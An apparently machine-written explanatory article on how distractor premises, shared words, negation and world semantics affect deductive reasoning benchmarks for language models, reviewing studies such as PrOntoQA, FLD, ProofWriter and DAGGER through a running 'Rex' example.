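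| Noise type | Similar change to the Rex problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse an edge off the main chain | With D3, D5 and D6 present, "every lempus is a dumpus" becomes "every dumpus is a lempus" | Rex is now both bright and not bright |
| Add a new node with one edge | Add D3 or D4 | A forward fork or a backward fork |
| Add a new node with two edges | Add "every tumpus is a dumpus" and "every vumpus is a dumpus" | Two forward forks that meet in a dead end |
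| Add an edge between two nodes off the chain | With D3 and D4 present, add "every grimpus is a dumpus" | A loop that the model can't prune |
| Add an edge between two nodes on the chain | Add "every tumpus is bright" | A second, shorter proof |
| Change the relation on an edge off the chain | D4 becomes "every grimpus is not bright" | The backward fork disappears |
| Add two connected nodes, separate from the rest | Add D1 | No fork |

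A change can leave the proof intact and still make a deduction problem unsound. One of these changes makes the theory inconsistent, and another creates a second proof. The change in the third row is safe only because both rules conclude "dumpus" and no rule uses it as a premise.

The experiment on these noise types compared a symbolic solver with and without path-finding, on 100 noisy samples of each type. The solver did at least as well with path-finding for every type. Without path-finding, it was particularly sensitive to extra edges between irrelevant nodes and extra edges on the main chain. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues note that the random relations can contradict each other and that the solver without path-finding handles contradictions poorly, even irrelevant ones. A language model may react quite differently, so these results don't show which of the seven types distract language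 models most.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

A yes/no score is a poor way to detect whether a model followed the wrong branch in the Rex problem with D3 and D4. The only conclusion about brightness on any branch is "bright", so the model could still answer "yes", and the experimenter needs to look at its steps.

Saparov and He did this by translating each sentence of a model's written reasoning into logic and classifying it in three ways. The first is *validity*, or whether the step follows from earlier statements. A step is strictly valid if it needs only the kind of inference used in the recorded proofs, here applying a rule to an individual. It is broadly valid if it needs a stronger kind of inference, such as deriving "every wumpus is a vumpus" from "every wumpus is a tumpus" and "every tumpus is a vumpus". Otherwise, it is invalid, as when a model applies D4 backwards to infer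 that Rex is a grimpus because he is bright.

The second is *atomicity*. A strictly valid step is atomic if it applies exactly one rule. Going straight from "Rex is a tumpus" to "Rex is bright" is valid but not atomic, because it skips "Rex is a vumpus". Finally, a step is *misleading* if it starts from statements in the recorded proof but reaches a conclusion outside it. "Rex is a tumpus, so Rex is a dumpus" is strictly valid, atomic and misleading. Read literally, the definition covers only the step where the model leaves the proof. Any further step from "Rex is a dumpus" would not count as misleading, because it would start from a statement outside the proof.

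The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, with eight worked examples in each prompt and 400 problems for each combination of settings. Most of the largest InstructGPT model's steps were strictly valid, even in failed proofs. Saparov and He looked for the first step in each failed proof that wasn't strictly valid, atomic and correct. It was far more often a valid, atomic, misleading step than any other kind. Smaller models' first error was more likely to be an invalid or skipped step.

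The largest model sometimes recovered from misleading steps, which appeared in many of its correct proofs. But the longer it stayed away from the recorded proof, the less likely it was to return. It was much less likely to take a misleading step when the problem used real nouns in true statements, such as "every cat is a carnivore". Knowing the subject may have helped the model choose the right step, or may have let it skip steps.

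These results are from 2022 and cover GPT-3-era models, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The misleading steps show that InstructGPT often chose badly when it wrote a proof forwards, but they don't show that PrOntoQA requires search. Each concept in PrOntoQA's line of concepts has at most one supertype and one property, so a forward reasoner has at most two rules to choose from at each step. One of these rules often gives a property from which nothing further follows. A backward reasoner has no choice to make, because only one rule concludes each concept or property. The added distractor doesn't change this, because it is about the opposite property.

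### Training on graphs that require search

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tried to remove the shortcuts by controlling the whole graph. They gave small transformers a list of arrows, a start and a goal, and asked for the next point on a path from the start to the goal. This is the same task as choosing the next step of a proof in which every rule has one condition. The graphs had no cycles and always contained a path to the goal.

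They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps a model has to search forwards before it can tell which first step is right. Lookahead is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong path from the start, whichever is shorter. If the search starts at "tumpus" and D3 is the only distractor, the lookahead is 1, because the wrong path stops after one step.

They compared three ways to generate graphs. The *naive* method draws arrows at random, which usually gives a lookahead of only 1 or 2. The *star* method draws several separate chains of equal length from the start and puts the goal at the end of one of them. The *balanced* method also begins with a chain to the goal and several wrong chains of the same length or one step longer. It then removes two cues found in the star graph, where the start is the only point with no arrow leading into it and every other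 point has exactly one. It can add a chain that leads into the start, and it adds extra points with up to three arrows in and three out, which creates backward forks and lets branches rejoin.

These differences had a large effect on what the transformers learned. Each model in the main comparison had six layers and trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 points:

- The model trained on naive graphs had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, even ones that occurred in its training data, such as 5. It had simply seen very few of them.
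- The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones.
- The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

A model trained on balanced data with lookaheads of 12 or less also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing larger. Models trained on sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" instead of arrows learned in a very similar way. This makes it more plausible that the lessons about graph design carry over to deduction problems in English.

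#### A model can follow every branch at once

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues also examined how the successful models worked. They changed attention weights and inputs one at a time to see which mattered, then reconstructed the computation. For each point in the graph, the model seemed to store a set of points reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, so if 3 was reachable from 1 and 5 from 3, the model could record that 5 was reachable from 1. In principle, the distance covered can double with each layer. The researchers found this pattern in almost all the examples they analysed from trained models, but note that the models may also use other methods.

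A model that works like this follows all the branches at the same time, so it never has to guess at a fork and the 1-in-8 calculation doesn't apply to it. It fails when a branch is longer than its layers can cover, so the length of the dead ends affects it more than the number of forks.

Theoretical results are consistent with this. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps, or 9 steps with six layers. The proof shows only that weights with this ability exist. Their result about learning covers only a two-layer model, trained on specially prepared data to write out a depth-first search, following one branch to its end and then backing up to the last fork. Writing out the search leaves the model less to work out before each step, because it can discover a dead end by following the branch.

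It is much less certain whether ordinary training produces this ability. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues found that, with the number of layers fixed, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew. Making the model bigger didn't reliably help, and models that wrote out a depth-first search also had trouble with larger graphs. The researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to give transformers robust search abilities. However, they tested tiny models trained from scratch on one task, and they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently.

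### Long searches in reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on large models. They used DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with three *reasoning models* (DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o3), which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They ran o3 on only a small part of the data because of its cost.

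R1 scored 96% and o3-mini 99% on the hard part of NLGraph, an existing benchmark. But its graphs are random and dense, and Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that the graphs' average lookahead is at most about 1.8. They therefore built a dataset of 2,220 problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start. They rejected any graph with more than one path to the goal, which corresponds to checking that a proof is unique. They turned each graph into two problems, one to find a full path through a list of numbered arrows and the other to give the next step of a proof in English with invented words.

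On the path problems, every model's accuracy dropped sharply at some lookahead, and the drop came at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. The reasoning models stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the other two models did. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 found 10% of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more. On the proof problems, the accuracy of R1 and o3 began to collapse between lookaheads of 10 and 64.

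On the proof problems with large lookaheads, accuracy settled at around 1/2 with two branches and 1/4 with four, as it would if the models were guessing the first step. A full path is much harder to guess, so scoring the full path helps separate search from guessing. That method still applies to current models, but the exact points at which the five tested models failed probably don't, because all five date from 2025 or earlier.

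#### Is it the forks or the length?

Rameshkumar and colleagues argue that the drop reflects a limit on reasoning and not on output length, since R1 and o3-mini rarely ran out of tokens. But adding branches also gives the model a much longer list to read. Their generator needs at least one point for each step of each branch, so a problem with a lookahead of 300 has at least 601 points with two branches and at least 4,801 with sixteen. The earlier drop could therefore come from the extra branches or from the longer list.

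Their own control suggests that at least part of the difficulty is finding the next arrow in a long, shuffled list. The models did better on single chains, with no distractors or forks, than on graphs with two branches, but accuracy still fell as the chains got longer. When the arrows were listed in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect.

A cleaner test would keep the number of premises fixed. One version could combine a 300-rule proof with a 300-rule dead end that starts from the same fact, and the other could combine the same proof with a disconnected 300-rule chain. Any difference in accuracy would then be due to the connection rather than the amount of text.

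Lookahead also measures difficulty only for a search forward from the start. The generator sets the number of branches at the start and checks the lookahead, but it doesn't set how many arrows lead into each point on the path. The extra points it adds can create backward forks, but a problem may have a lookahead of 300 and very few such forks. A model could then work back from the goal with little or no searching, as long as it could keep finding the arrow that leads into the current point.

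#### What R1 did wrong

To see how the failures happened, Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning on problems with three branches and lookaheads of at least 300. In 20 cases where it wrongly reported that there was no path, they found that

- it left out a necessary arrow at some intermediate step in 15;
- it missed one of the arrows leading from the start in 5;
- it invented an arrow in 2.

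In 20 other cases where R1 gave an incorrect path, the most common error was inventing arrows. R1 did this in 16 cases, and in 11 of those it also left out a real arrow.

In the "no path" cases, R1 usually overlooked an arrow on the right branch, searched the wrong branch correctly to its end, and gave up. On Saparov and He's classification, the first step onto the wrong branch would be valid, atomic and misleading, like InstructGPT's typical error. But R1 may have noticed only one option rather than choosing badly between two. An experimenter can partly separate these failures by checking whether the model mentions the needed premise before it takes the wrong turn. If it doesn't, the experimenter can move that premise next to the fork and see whether the error goes away.

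## What do shared entities and predicates test?

A dead end that starts at "tumpus" is connected to the proof and also repeats the word "tumpus", so if it lowers accuracy, either the connection or the repeated word could be responsible. Existing datasets tend to vary the two together. Islam and colleagues use distractor rules that share neither words nor connections with the proof chain, while Zheng and colleagues replace one term in a proof rule, which creates both a shared word and a connection.

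### Separating words from connections

A distractor can have either one without the other. "Rex is a gorpus" names Rex, but no rule links "gorpus" to the proof, so it is disconnected. "Every dumpus is a gorpus" repeats none of the proof's names, nouns or adjectives, but it is connected if D3, "every tumpus is a dumpus", is in the context. So a designer can put D3 in every context and then add one of these four sentences:

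| | Shares a word with the proof | Shares no word with the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | Every tumpus is a gorpus. | Every dumpus is a gorpus. |
| Disconnected | Rex is a gorpus. | Every sterpus is a gorpus. |

D3 is needed because any rule that connects directly to the proof must contain one of the proof's terms. A connected distractor that shares no words with the proof is therefore always at least one rule further away.

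Suppose we measure accuracy with D3 alone and then add each sentence in turn.

- If "every sterpus is a gorpus" lowers accuracy, extra text is enough to cause trouble.
- If "every dumpus is a gorpus" lowers it more, the connection matters, probably because the model follows the useless branch. The two sentences differ by only one word.
- If "every tumpus is a gorpus" lowers it more still, the cause is either the shared word or the shorter distance to the proof.
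- If "Rex is a gorpus" lowers accuracy, the right comparison is with "Sam is a gorpus", which is also a fact. A larger drop for Rex means that his name attracts the model.

One extra sentence will rarely change a strong model's accuracy, so a designer would add several of the same kind, each with a new noun in place of "gorpus". As with D3 and D4, a distracted model could still answer "yes", so the comparison is more sensitive if the model also has to list the premises it used.

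### Facts about Rex and facts about Sam

A *predicate* is a property that a sentence assigns to someone, such as being a tumpus or being bright. Distractors can share the proof's entity (Rex), its predicates, or both.

"Rex is a gorpus" shares only the entity. It is true but useless, so the model has to ignore it. A model that works backwards from "bright" never reaches it. One that works forwards has two facts about Rex to start from, but it can drop this one immediately because no rule applies to gorpuses. Choosing between the two facts becomes harder if the designer adds a chain of rules starting from "gorpus".

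"Sam is a tumpus" shares only a predicate, so the model has to keep track of which property belongs to whom. (The definition of connection ignores names, so this fact counts as connected at "tumpus" even though no proof about Rex can use it.) But the sentence is a poor test in the original problem, because the proof's rules make Sam bright too, and a model that confuses him with Rex still gets the right answer.

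D5, the mirror chain about Sam, is better because it ends in "not bright". We can also swap the two names, so that Rex is a zumpus and Sam is a wumpus. The right answer then changes from "yes" to "no", although the context contains exactly the same words. A model that ignores who has which property will give the same answer both times and score 50%. (This is also what makes mirror chains useful for interventions on a model's internal values.)

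Another way to detect confusion is to look at what the model writes. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024) includes distractors about people such as "Alice's mother", a phrase that contains a familiar name but refers to someone else. It counts how often the subject of a distractor appears among the facts the model uses.

In the Rex problem, a distractor that shares both the entity and a predicate can be a conditional, such as "if Rex is a grimpus, then Rex is a vumpus". This tests whether the model detects that nothing proves the condition. A simple fact wouldn't work, because "Rex is a vumpus" would create a second, shorter proof, and "Rex is not a vumpus" would contradict the original one.

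### The same three kinds in arithmetic

The best comparison of these kinds comes from arithmetic. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) took 1,250 Bangla word problems from the existing sets MGSM and MSVAMP and made three versions of each. A language model wrote the distractors and chose where to insert them, leaving the original text unchanged. GPT-4.1 then checked that the answer had not changed, and a native speaker reviewed the problems.

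| Type of distractor | What it shares | Example | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related entity | the kind of quantity | Jean's sister has 18 lollipops | 46–94% |
| Orthogonal attribute | the entity | Pancho's daily walk takes 1.5 hours (the question is about miles) | 24–81% |
| Null-effect event | both | Lloyd's friend wanted 3 dozen of his eggs but didn't buy them | 27–86% |

The ranges run from the best to the worst of the models compared. Al Nazi and colleagues report that related-entity distractors were the hardest for all of them. In the lollipop problem, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2 and packs the rest in bags of 2, filling 14 bags. Google's Gemma 3 12B also counted her sister's 18 lollipops and 50 on sale in a shop, and answered 48. Qwen 3 8B, a small reasoning model, added only the sister's 18 and answered 23.

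Some of these errors don't come from distractors, since Gemma 3 12B got 23% of the original MGSM problems wrong without them. In the Pancho example, it counted the weekend as one day instead of two, a mistake unrelated to the distractors about walking times. Such errors matter less for comparing the three types, because 3,685 of the 3,750 altered problems passed the checks, so each type has nearly the same underlying problems.

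Related-entity distractors may cause more errors because models find it harder to keep track of owners than to ignore useless facts, or just because the distractor's number fits the calculation. The sister's lollipops can be added to Jean's, whereas hours can't sensibly be added to miles. A fourth type of distractor, about another person and another attribute, would help to separate the two explanations. If "Jean's sister walked 3 miles" caused few errors, different ownership alone would not explain the errors her lollipops cause.

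Training models to label irrelevant quantities seems to help. Al Nazi and colleagues trained Gemma models to write a problem as a graph of calculations and mark each quantity that the answer doesn't need. For the 12B model, training without these marks lowered accuracy on MSVAMP problems with distractors from 65.4% to 60.4%, but hardly changed it on the original problems (76.8% to 76.2%). The main experiments used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, so the error rates are weak evidence about today's strongest models. The order of difficulty might be the same for those models, but that needs testing.

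### Near-misses made from the same words

If the needed premises use different words from the distractors, a model can find them without reasoning. Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs*, tested how far a simple comparison of vectors can go when the words are nearly the same. An *embedding* E turns a sentence into a vector. They added the vectors of two premises and compared the sum with the vector of a conclusion, using cosine similarity, which is highest for vectors that point in the same direction. Their hope was that

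cos(E(p₁) + E(p₂), E(c)) > cos(E(p₁) + E(p₂), E(x))

whenever c follows from premises p₁ and p₂ and x does not.

GPT-3.5 generated 140 two-premise deductions and then altered the premises in four ways. For example, the conclusion "a Granny Smith is a type of fruit" needs the premise "a Granny Smith is a type of apple", and the false version replaces "apple" with "fish". Given the conclusion, each method ranked the right pair of premises against the altered pairs. A method scored 1 for ranking the right pair first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.

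The table gives average scores for three methods. BM25 is a standard search formula based on shared words. SCSearch is a trained transformer that reads the premises and the conclusion together. The random-order column is calculated from the average score of a random order, which is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n for n pairs.

| Altered premises | Wrong pairs | Random order | BM25 | GPT-3 embeddings | SCSearch |
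|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 15 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| False | 3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Wrong quantifier (such as "some" for "all") | 3 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Negated | 3 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

BM25's 0.45 on false premises is worse than guessing, as the random-order column shows. It did well only against irrelevant facts, which tend to share fewer words with the conclusion than the right premises do. It failed against near-misses made from almost the same words. The embeddings did much better on those near-misses, so they must capture something beyond shared words.

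GPT-3 embeddings still weren't reliable at selecting premises. For the conclusion "the store is closed", they ranked the right pair ("if it is Sunday, the store is closed" and "it is Sunday") tenth out of sixteen. Each of the top five pairs contained one of the right premises and one irrelevant fact, such as "I need to buy groceries".

The embeddings' advantage also shrank in proofs of several steps, where the method had to choose premises for a distant goal. On EntailmentBank, a set of proofs about school science, a program completed 49% of the proofs when guided by GPT-3 embeddings, 43% with BM25 and 61% with SCSearch. Picking distractors with similar words doesn't guarantee that word matching will fail, since BM25 did this well even though the distractors in this version of EntailmentBank are worded similarly to the needed facts.

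### Swapping one word in a needed sentence

The most direct way to make a near-miss is to copy a needed premise and change one word. Morishita and colleagues make the *linguistic distractors* in their FLD dataset this way. Their program picks a word at random and replaces it with another of the same part of speech. In their example, "if it is not the fact that a sun rises" becomes "if it is not the lion that a sun rises".

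What such a distractor tests depends on which word changes. In the Rex problem,

- "Rex is a wumpus" could become "Sam is a wumpus", which tests whether the model keeps track of names;
- "every tumpus is a vumpus" could become "every tumpus is a gorpus", which adds a forward fork;
- the same rule could become "every gorpus is a vumpus", which adds a backward fork;
- it could also become "every wumpus is a vumpus", which is not a distractor at all, because it creates a shorter proof.

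In the "lion" example, the original sentence uses "it is not the fact that" to express a negation. The altered sentence is close to nonsense, and a model could reject it for that reason alone. Morishita and colleagues also swap the word after turning the logical formulas into English, so the new sentence has no formula that a prover could check. It would be safer to swap a symbol in the formula and recheck the proofs before writing the English.

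FLD randomly mixes linguistic distractors with distractors that alter the logical form of a needed premise and distractors that add an unrelated proof tree. A single accuracy score therefore can't show which type caused the errors.

### Asking a model to list the needed premises

*Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) measured premise selection more directly. It used three real-world ontologies, which are far larger than PrOntoQA's short lines of concepts. One, the medical ontology Snomed CT, has over 350,000 formal statements, or *axioms*. A model received a conclusion and a shuffled, numbered list of axioms, and had to give the numbers of the axioms that the conclusion needs.

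A good answer is complete (it leaves out no needed axiom) and concise (it adds no others). The *Jaccard similarity* measures both. If N is the set of needed axioms and S is the set the model lists, the score is |S ∩ N| / |S ∪ N|, the number of axioms in both sets divided by the number in either. For the full Rex problem, with four needed premises out of thirteen, a model would score 0.80 if it listed the four plus D3, 0.75 if it listed only three of the four, and 0.31 if it listed all thirteen. Since 0.80 and 0.75 come from opposite mistakes, missing and extra premises are worth reporting separately.

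Yang and colleagues choose distractor axioms by meaning. They translate each axiom into English and turn the conclusion into a question of the form "Why is A a subclass of B?". They then select axioms by the distance between their embeddings and the question's, excluding any axiom in a minimal proof of the conclusion. They considered selecting by logical structure but chose embeddings for simplicity. The distractors therefore resemble the conclusion, but the method does not control whether they connect to the proof.

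Shared entities and predicates can make the distractors look more relevant than some of the needed axioms. The Rex question mentions Rex and brightness, but rules 1 and 2 mention neither. A search for sentences similar to the question would probably find "every grimpus is bright" before either rule.

OpenAI's o4-mini had an average similarity of 99.5% on Snomed CT when there were as many unneeded axioms as needed ones. This fell to 95.5%, 87.7% and 79.0% with 5, 10 and 20 times as many unneeded axioms. Yang and colleagues report a drop of about 47%, but they also count badly formatted answers as failures, and these rose from 8% to 38%. Among correctly formatted answers, the drop was about 21%. Some of that drop may come from the longer list of axioms rather than from the resemblance between unneeded and needed ones. Replacing the similar axioms with the same number of random ones would show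 how much.

Listing every axiom is a useful baseline, which scores 50% when there are equal numbers of needed and unneeded axioms. Qwen2.5-32B scored 39.8% on Snomed CT and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.2%, so both would have done better by listing every axiom. The standard prompt also states that only half of the axioms are necessary, which reveals the size of the correct answer and is true only when the numbers are equal.

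### Matching the vocabulary

Before testing a model, a designer should measure how well the words alone identify the needed premises. *LogiQA* (2020), a set of four-option reading questions, ran a similar check on its answers by picking the option that shares the most words with the passage. That option was right 28.37% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance, but every model tested chose it more than 28.37% of the time.

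For a feature such as the number of words a premise shares with the question, one can compute the probability that a randomly chosen needed premise has a higher value than a randomly chosen distractor, counting a tie as half. A result of 0.5 means that neither group tends to have higher values overall. For word overlap, a result above 0.5 means that needed premises tend to share more words with the question than distractors do, and below 0.5 they tend to share fewer.

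The table applies this to the four premises of Rex's proof, with different distractors added. The second feature is the number of other premises in the context that share a word with a given premise. Both columns exclude words such as "every", "is" and "not".

| Distractors added to the proof | Words shared with the question | Other premises sharing a word |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| D2 and D4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
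| D5 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Matched chain | 0.50 | 0.50 |

D1 is easy to spot because its words occur nowhere else. D2 and D4 mention brightness, so they overlap with the question more than the needed premises do, much like the ontology distractors. For D5, only the names create an imbalance, since the question mentions Rex but not Sam. A question has to name someone, but adding "Rex is a gorpus" lowers the figure to 0.55.

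The matched chain removes both differences:

> Rex is a gorpus. Every lorpus is a gorpus. Every lorpus is a shumpus. Every shumpus is not bright.

Each line of the distractor chain has the same overlap as the corresponding line of the proof. "Rex" and "bright" each occur once in each chain, and every noun occurs twice. As in the earlier "lempus" example, the distractor chain fails only because one rule is reversed, and the designer should vary which one.

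Distractors written by a language model should also be checked for telltale words. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) prompts a language model for sentences about a different person, place or event. To keep these sentences from changing the answer, the prompt forbids numbers and requires each sentence to contain a marker such as "another", "elsewhere" or "unrelated". A model solving the problems could learn to discard any sentence with such a marker, without working out who or what it is about.

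An average of 0.5, like a correlation near zero, can hide two cues that cancel out. A stricter check is to train a small classifier on word counts alone, including overlap with the question, and test it on new problems. If the classifier can find the needed premises, a language model might be finding them the same way.

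## What do negated rules add, and when do they break a problem?

Adding "not" to a premise changes its wording even less than swapping a noun does, but it can reverse the meaning. It is also riskier, because a negated distractor can contradict the proof, change the answer or become part of a second proof. Whether any of these happens often depends on which logic the dataset uses.

### Four ways to negate a distractor

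The examples below use Rex's proof with the open-world reading and forward inference. The last one adds the fact "Rex is round" and changes rule 2 to "every round tumpus is a vumpus".

| What is negated | Distractor | What a model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | Every yumpus is not bright. (D2) | which answer the rule supports |
| A condition | Every tumpus that is not a grimpus is not bright. | whether anything proves that Rex is not a grimpus |
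| A whole premise | It is false that every tumpus is a grimpus. Every grimpus is not bright. | how much of the sentence "false" covers |
| One part of a needed rule | Every tumpus that is not round is a vumpus. | which of two similar rules applies |

D2 mainly tests whether a model reads polarity. The negated condition is harder because the context doesn't settle whether Rex is a grimpus. A model that treats unproven statements as false will apply the rule and answer "no".

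In the third row, the denial means only that at least one tumpus is not a grimpus. A model that skips "it is false that" will conclude that Rex is a grimpus and therefore not bright.

The last row follows the *logical distractors* in FLD. Morishita and colleagues give (¬A ∧ B) → C as an example distractor for the needed rule (A ∧ B) → C, where ¬ means "not". Here, A is "round", B is "tumpus" and C is "vumpus". Both rules lead to the same conclusion, so picking the wrong one doesn't change the answer. To make the mistake change the answer, a designer can instead use "every tumpus that is not round is a gorpus" and "every gorpus is not bright".

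A near copy doesn't have to contain a negation. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, replaced FLD's distractors with ones that lack a needed piece of information. If the proof needs F → H, the distractor is (F ∧ G) → H. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 52.2 on other logic benchmarks after training on this corpus with distractors, and 49.9 after training on it without them.

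### Contradicting the proof

A reachable rule that ends in "not bright" contradicts the conclusion of Rex's proof, but a negated rule can also contradict an intermediate step. "Every tumpus is not a vumpus" differs from rule 2 by one word and applies whenever rule 2 does, so Rex is both a vumpus and not a vumpus. Forward inference still proves "Rex is bright" and never proves "Rex is not bright", so a program that checks only the answer would miss the contradiction.

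The program should instead derive every conclusion it can and look for any statement that appears together with its negation. A denied rule, such as "it is false that every tumpus is a vumpus", requires a logic solver because forward inference can't apply a denial. In a near copy of a needed rule, negating a condition is safer than negating the conclusion.

The first version of FLD contained some examples with contradicting proofs, though Morishita and colleagues don't attribute the contradictions to distractors. After they fixed this, the proof accuracy of a trained T5 model rose from 66.4% to 75.8%.

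*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) adds contradictory rules on purpose. Accuracy fell to zero for three model families (BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama), although they performed well when the rules were reworded without changing their meaning. This result shows how models respond to inconsistent premises, not whether they select the right ones.

A designer can keep opposing rules if the problem states which one takes priority, as *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) does. Suppose we add "every tumpus that is also a grimpus is not bright" to the Rex problem. No step of the proof applies this new rule, whichever rule has priority. A model can ignore it if rule 3 has priority, but if the new rule does, the model has to check that nothing proves Rex is a grimpus before it answers "yes".

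### Firing under the closed-world reading

ProofWriter shows how much the meaning of "not" matters. In its theories without negation, the closed-world and open-world readings prove the same statements and differ only in whether they call the rest "false" or "unknown". For theories with negation, Tafjord and colleagues generated separate sets:

- In the closed-world set, "not" can appear in a rule's conditions, where it means that the statement can't be proved. This is called *negation as failure*.
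- In the open-world set, "not" can also appear in facts and conclusions, and a negated condition holds only if the theory proves the negation.

In one of their examples, Erin is young, and a rule states that anyone who is young and not kind is big. The rule is a distractor for the example's question, which is about Charlie, who is kind. But the sentences shown don't prove that Erin is kind, so under the closed-world reading the rule makes her big, and another rule then makes her quiet. Under the open-world reading, it is unknown whether she is big or quiet.

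Adding a negated rule can also change the answer to the Rex question. Without rule 2, the closed-world answer to "Is Rex bright?" is "no". If we add "every tumpus that is not a grimpus is bright", the answer becomes "yes", because Rex is a tumpus and nothing proves that he is a grimpus. With rule 2, the answer is "yes" either way, but the added rule creates a second, shorter proof.

New premises can also break a closed-world proof. If rule 3 were "every vumpus that is not a grimpus is bright", adding "every tumpus is a grimpus" would block it. Even a fact about an unrelated person can change what is provable. If a theory contains the rule "if someone is not blue then Bob is happy" and everyone in it is blue, adding a fact about Sam could make "Bob is happy" provable. ProofWriter's closed-world set excludes such rules because applying them requires knowing who else is in the theory.

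Deletion tests can also fail when a problem contains negated rules. Suppose a problem includes the FLD-style near copy "every tumpus that is not round is a vumpus", and the test deletes the needed fact "Rex is round". Under the closed-world reading, Rex then counts as not round, so the near copy applies and Rex is still a vumpus. Clark and colleagues avoided this by running their deletion test only on theories without negation.

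To check for these failures, a generator should rerun inference under the dataset's own semantics after each addition and after any deletion the experiment will make, comparing both the answers and the proofs each time.

#### Loops through negation

A generator should also reject theories in which a statement depends on itself through negation. One example is the pair of rules "every wumpus that is not a grimpus is a dumpus" and "every wumpus that is not a dumpus is a grimpus". If Rex is a wumpus, these rules don't determine whether he is a grimpus or a dumpus.

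Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, compare four standard ways to read such a theory. Applied to "Is Rex a dumpus?", they give four different results:

- The *credulous* answer is "yes", because he is one in at least one consistent assignment of truth values.
- The *skeptical* answer is "no", because he isn't one in all of them.
- The *well-founded* answer is "undefined".
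- A Prolog-style search, which tries to prove each statement in turn, never finishes.

The four readings always agree when the theory has no loops. With loops, even a disconnected distractor can break the problem. Suppose we add "Sam is a sterpus" and "every sterpus that is not a gorpus is a gorpus". No consistent assignment exists, since Sam is a gorpus only if he isn't one. The credulous answer to "Is Rex bright?" is then "no", because no assignment makes him bright, even though the proof that he is bright is intact.

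### Opening a second proof

*Contraposition* turns "every A is B" into "everything that is not B is not A". Forward inference doesn't use it, but classical logic allows it. Suppose we add this distractor to the Rex problem:

> Everything that is not bright is not a tumpus.

Forward inference never applies this rule, because nothing proves that Rex is not bright. But the rule's contrapositive is that every tumpus is bright, which gives a shorter proof that skips rules 2 and 3.

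Contraposition can also change answers to other questions. In an open-world theory that Tafjord and colleagues present, the lion is not big, and anything that chases the lion is big. It follows by contraposition that the lion doesn't chase itself, but their list of the theory's implications leaves this out. The answer to "Does the lion chase the lion?" is therefore "unknown" under their inference rules but "no" in classical logic.

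FLD's example of a logical distractor has a similar problem. FLD builds its proofs from the axioms of classical first-order logic, which allow reasoning by cases. Rex is either round or not round. If he is round, the needed rule implies that he is a vumpus, and if he isn't, the distractor does. The distractor is therefore part of a proof that doesn't need the fact "Rex is round".

FLD also creates "unknown" problems by dropping some of the needed facts. If a generator dropped only "Rex is round" from this problem, "Is Rex bright?" would get the label "unknown" although classical logic still proves "yes". (This follows from the published recipe and doesn't show how many FLD problems have the fault.)

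A generator can find second proofs of any kind in classical logic by deleting each needed premise in turn and using a solver to check whether the answer still follows from the rest. If it does, there is a second proof. This check detects every proof that uses a distractor essentially, provided that the theory is consistent and the original proof has no spare premises, because such a proof must leave out at least one of the original premises, or the distractor would be superfluous. The original Rex problem needs only four solver calls.

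#### Why the inference rules belong in the record

The table shows how each added premise affects the question "Is Rex bright?". The closed-world column follows ProofWriter's restrictions, and the fourth row uses the version with "Rex is round".

| Added premise | Open world, forward inference | Closed world | Classical logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tumpus that is not a grimpus is bright. | unused | second proof | unused |
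| The same rule and D4, "every grimpus is bright" | unused | second proof | second proof |
| Everything that is not bright is not a tumpus. | unused | not allowed | second proof |
| Every tumpus that is not round is a vumpus. | unused | unused until "Rex is round" is deleted | second proof |
| Every tumpus is not a vumpus. | contradiction | not allowed | contradiction |

The first four rows are all valid distractors under one set of rules but can fail under another. In Morishita and colleagues' comparison of datasets, RuleTaker uses 2 inference rules, FLD uses 13, and their later corpus uses about 50, including contraposition. A generator should therefore store the world reading and the permitted inference rules with each problem. The prompt should state them too, because otherwise a model may lose marks for using contraposition correctly.

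### "Not" as a cue

Uneven use of "not" can give away the answer. ProofWriter's deepest test set has about 2,000 questions at each proof depth from 0 to 5, plus 8,000 about statements with no proof. Under the closed-world reading, a question about a provable statement has the answer "true" if worded positively and "false" if it contains "not". These answers are reversed for unprovable statements.

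So a model that answers "true" unless the question contains "not" would score 60%. It would get all 12,000 questions about provable statements right, at every depth, and all the others wrong. Tafjord and colleagues' models scored about 99% or higher on both groups, so they weren't relying on this cue. A designer can remove the cue by using equal numbers of provable and unprovable statements for each wording.

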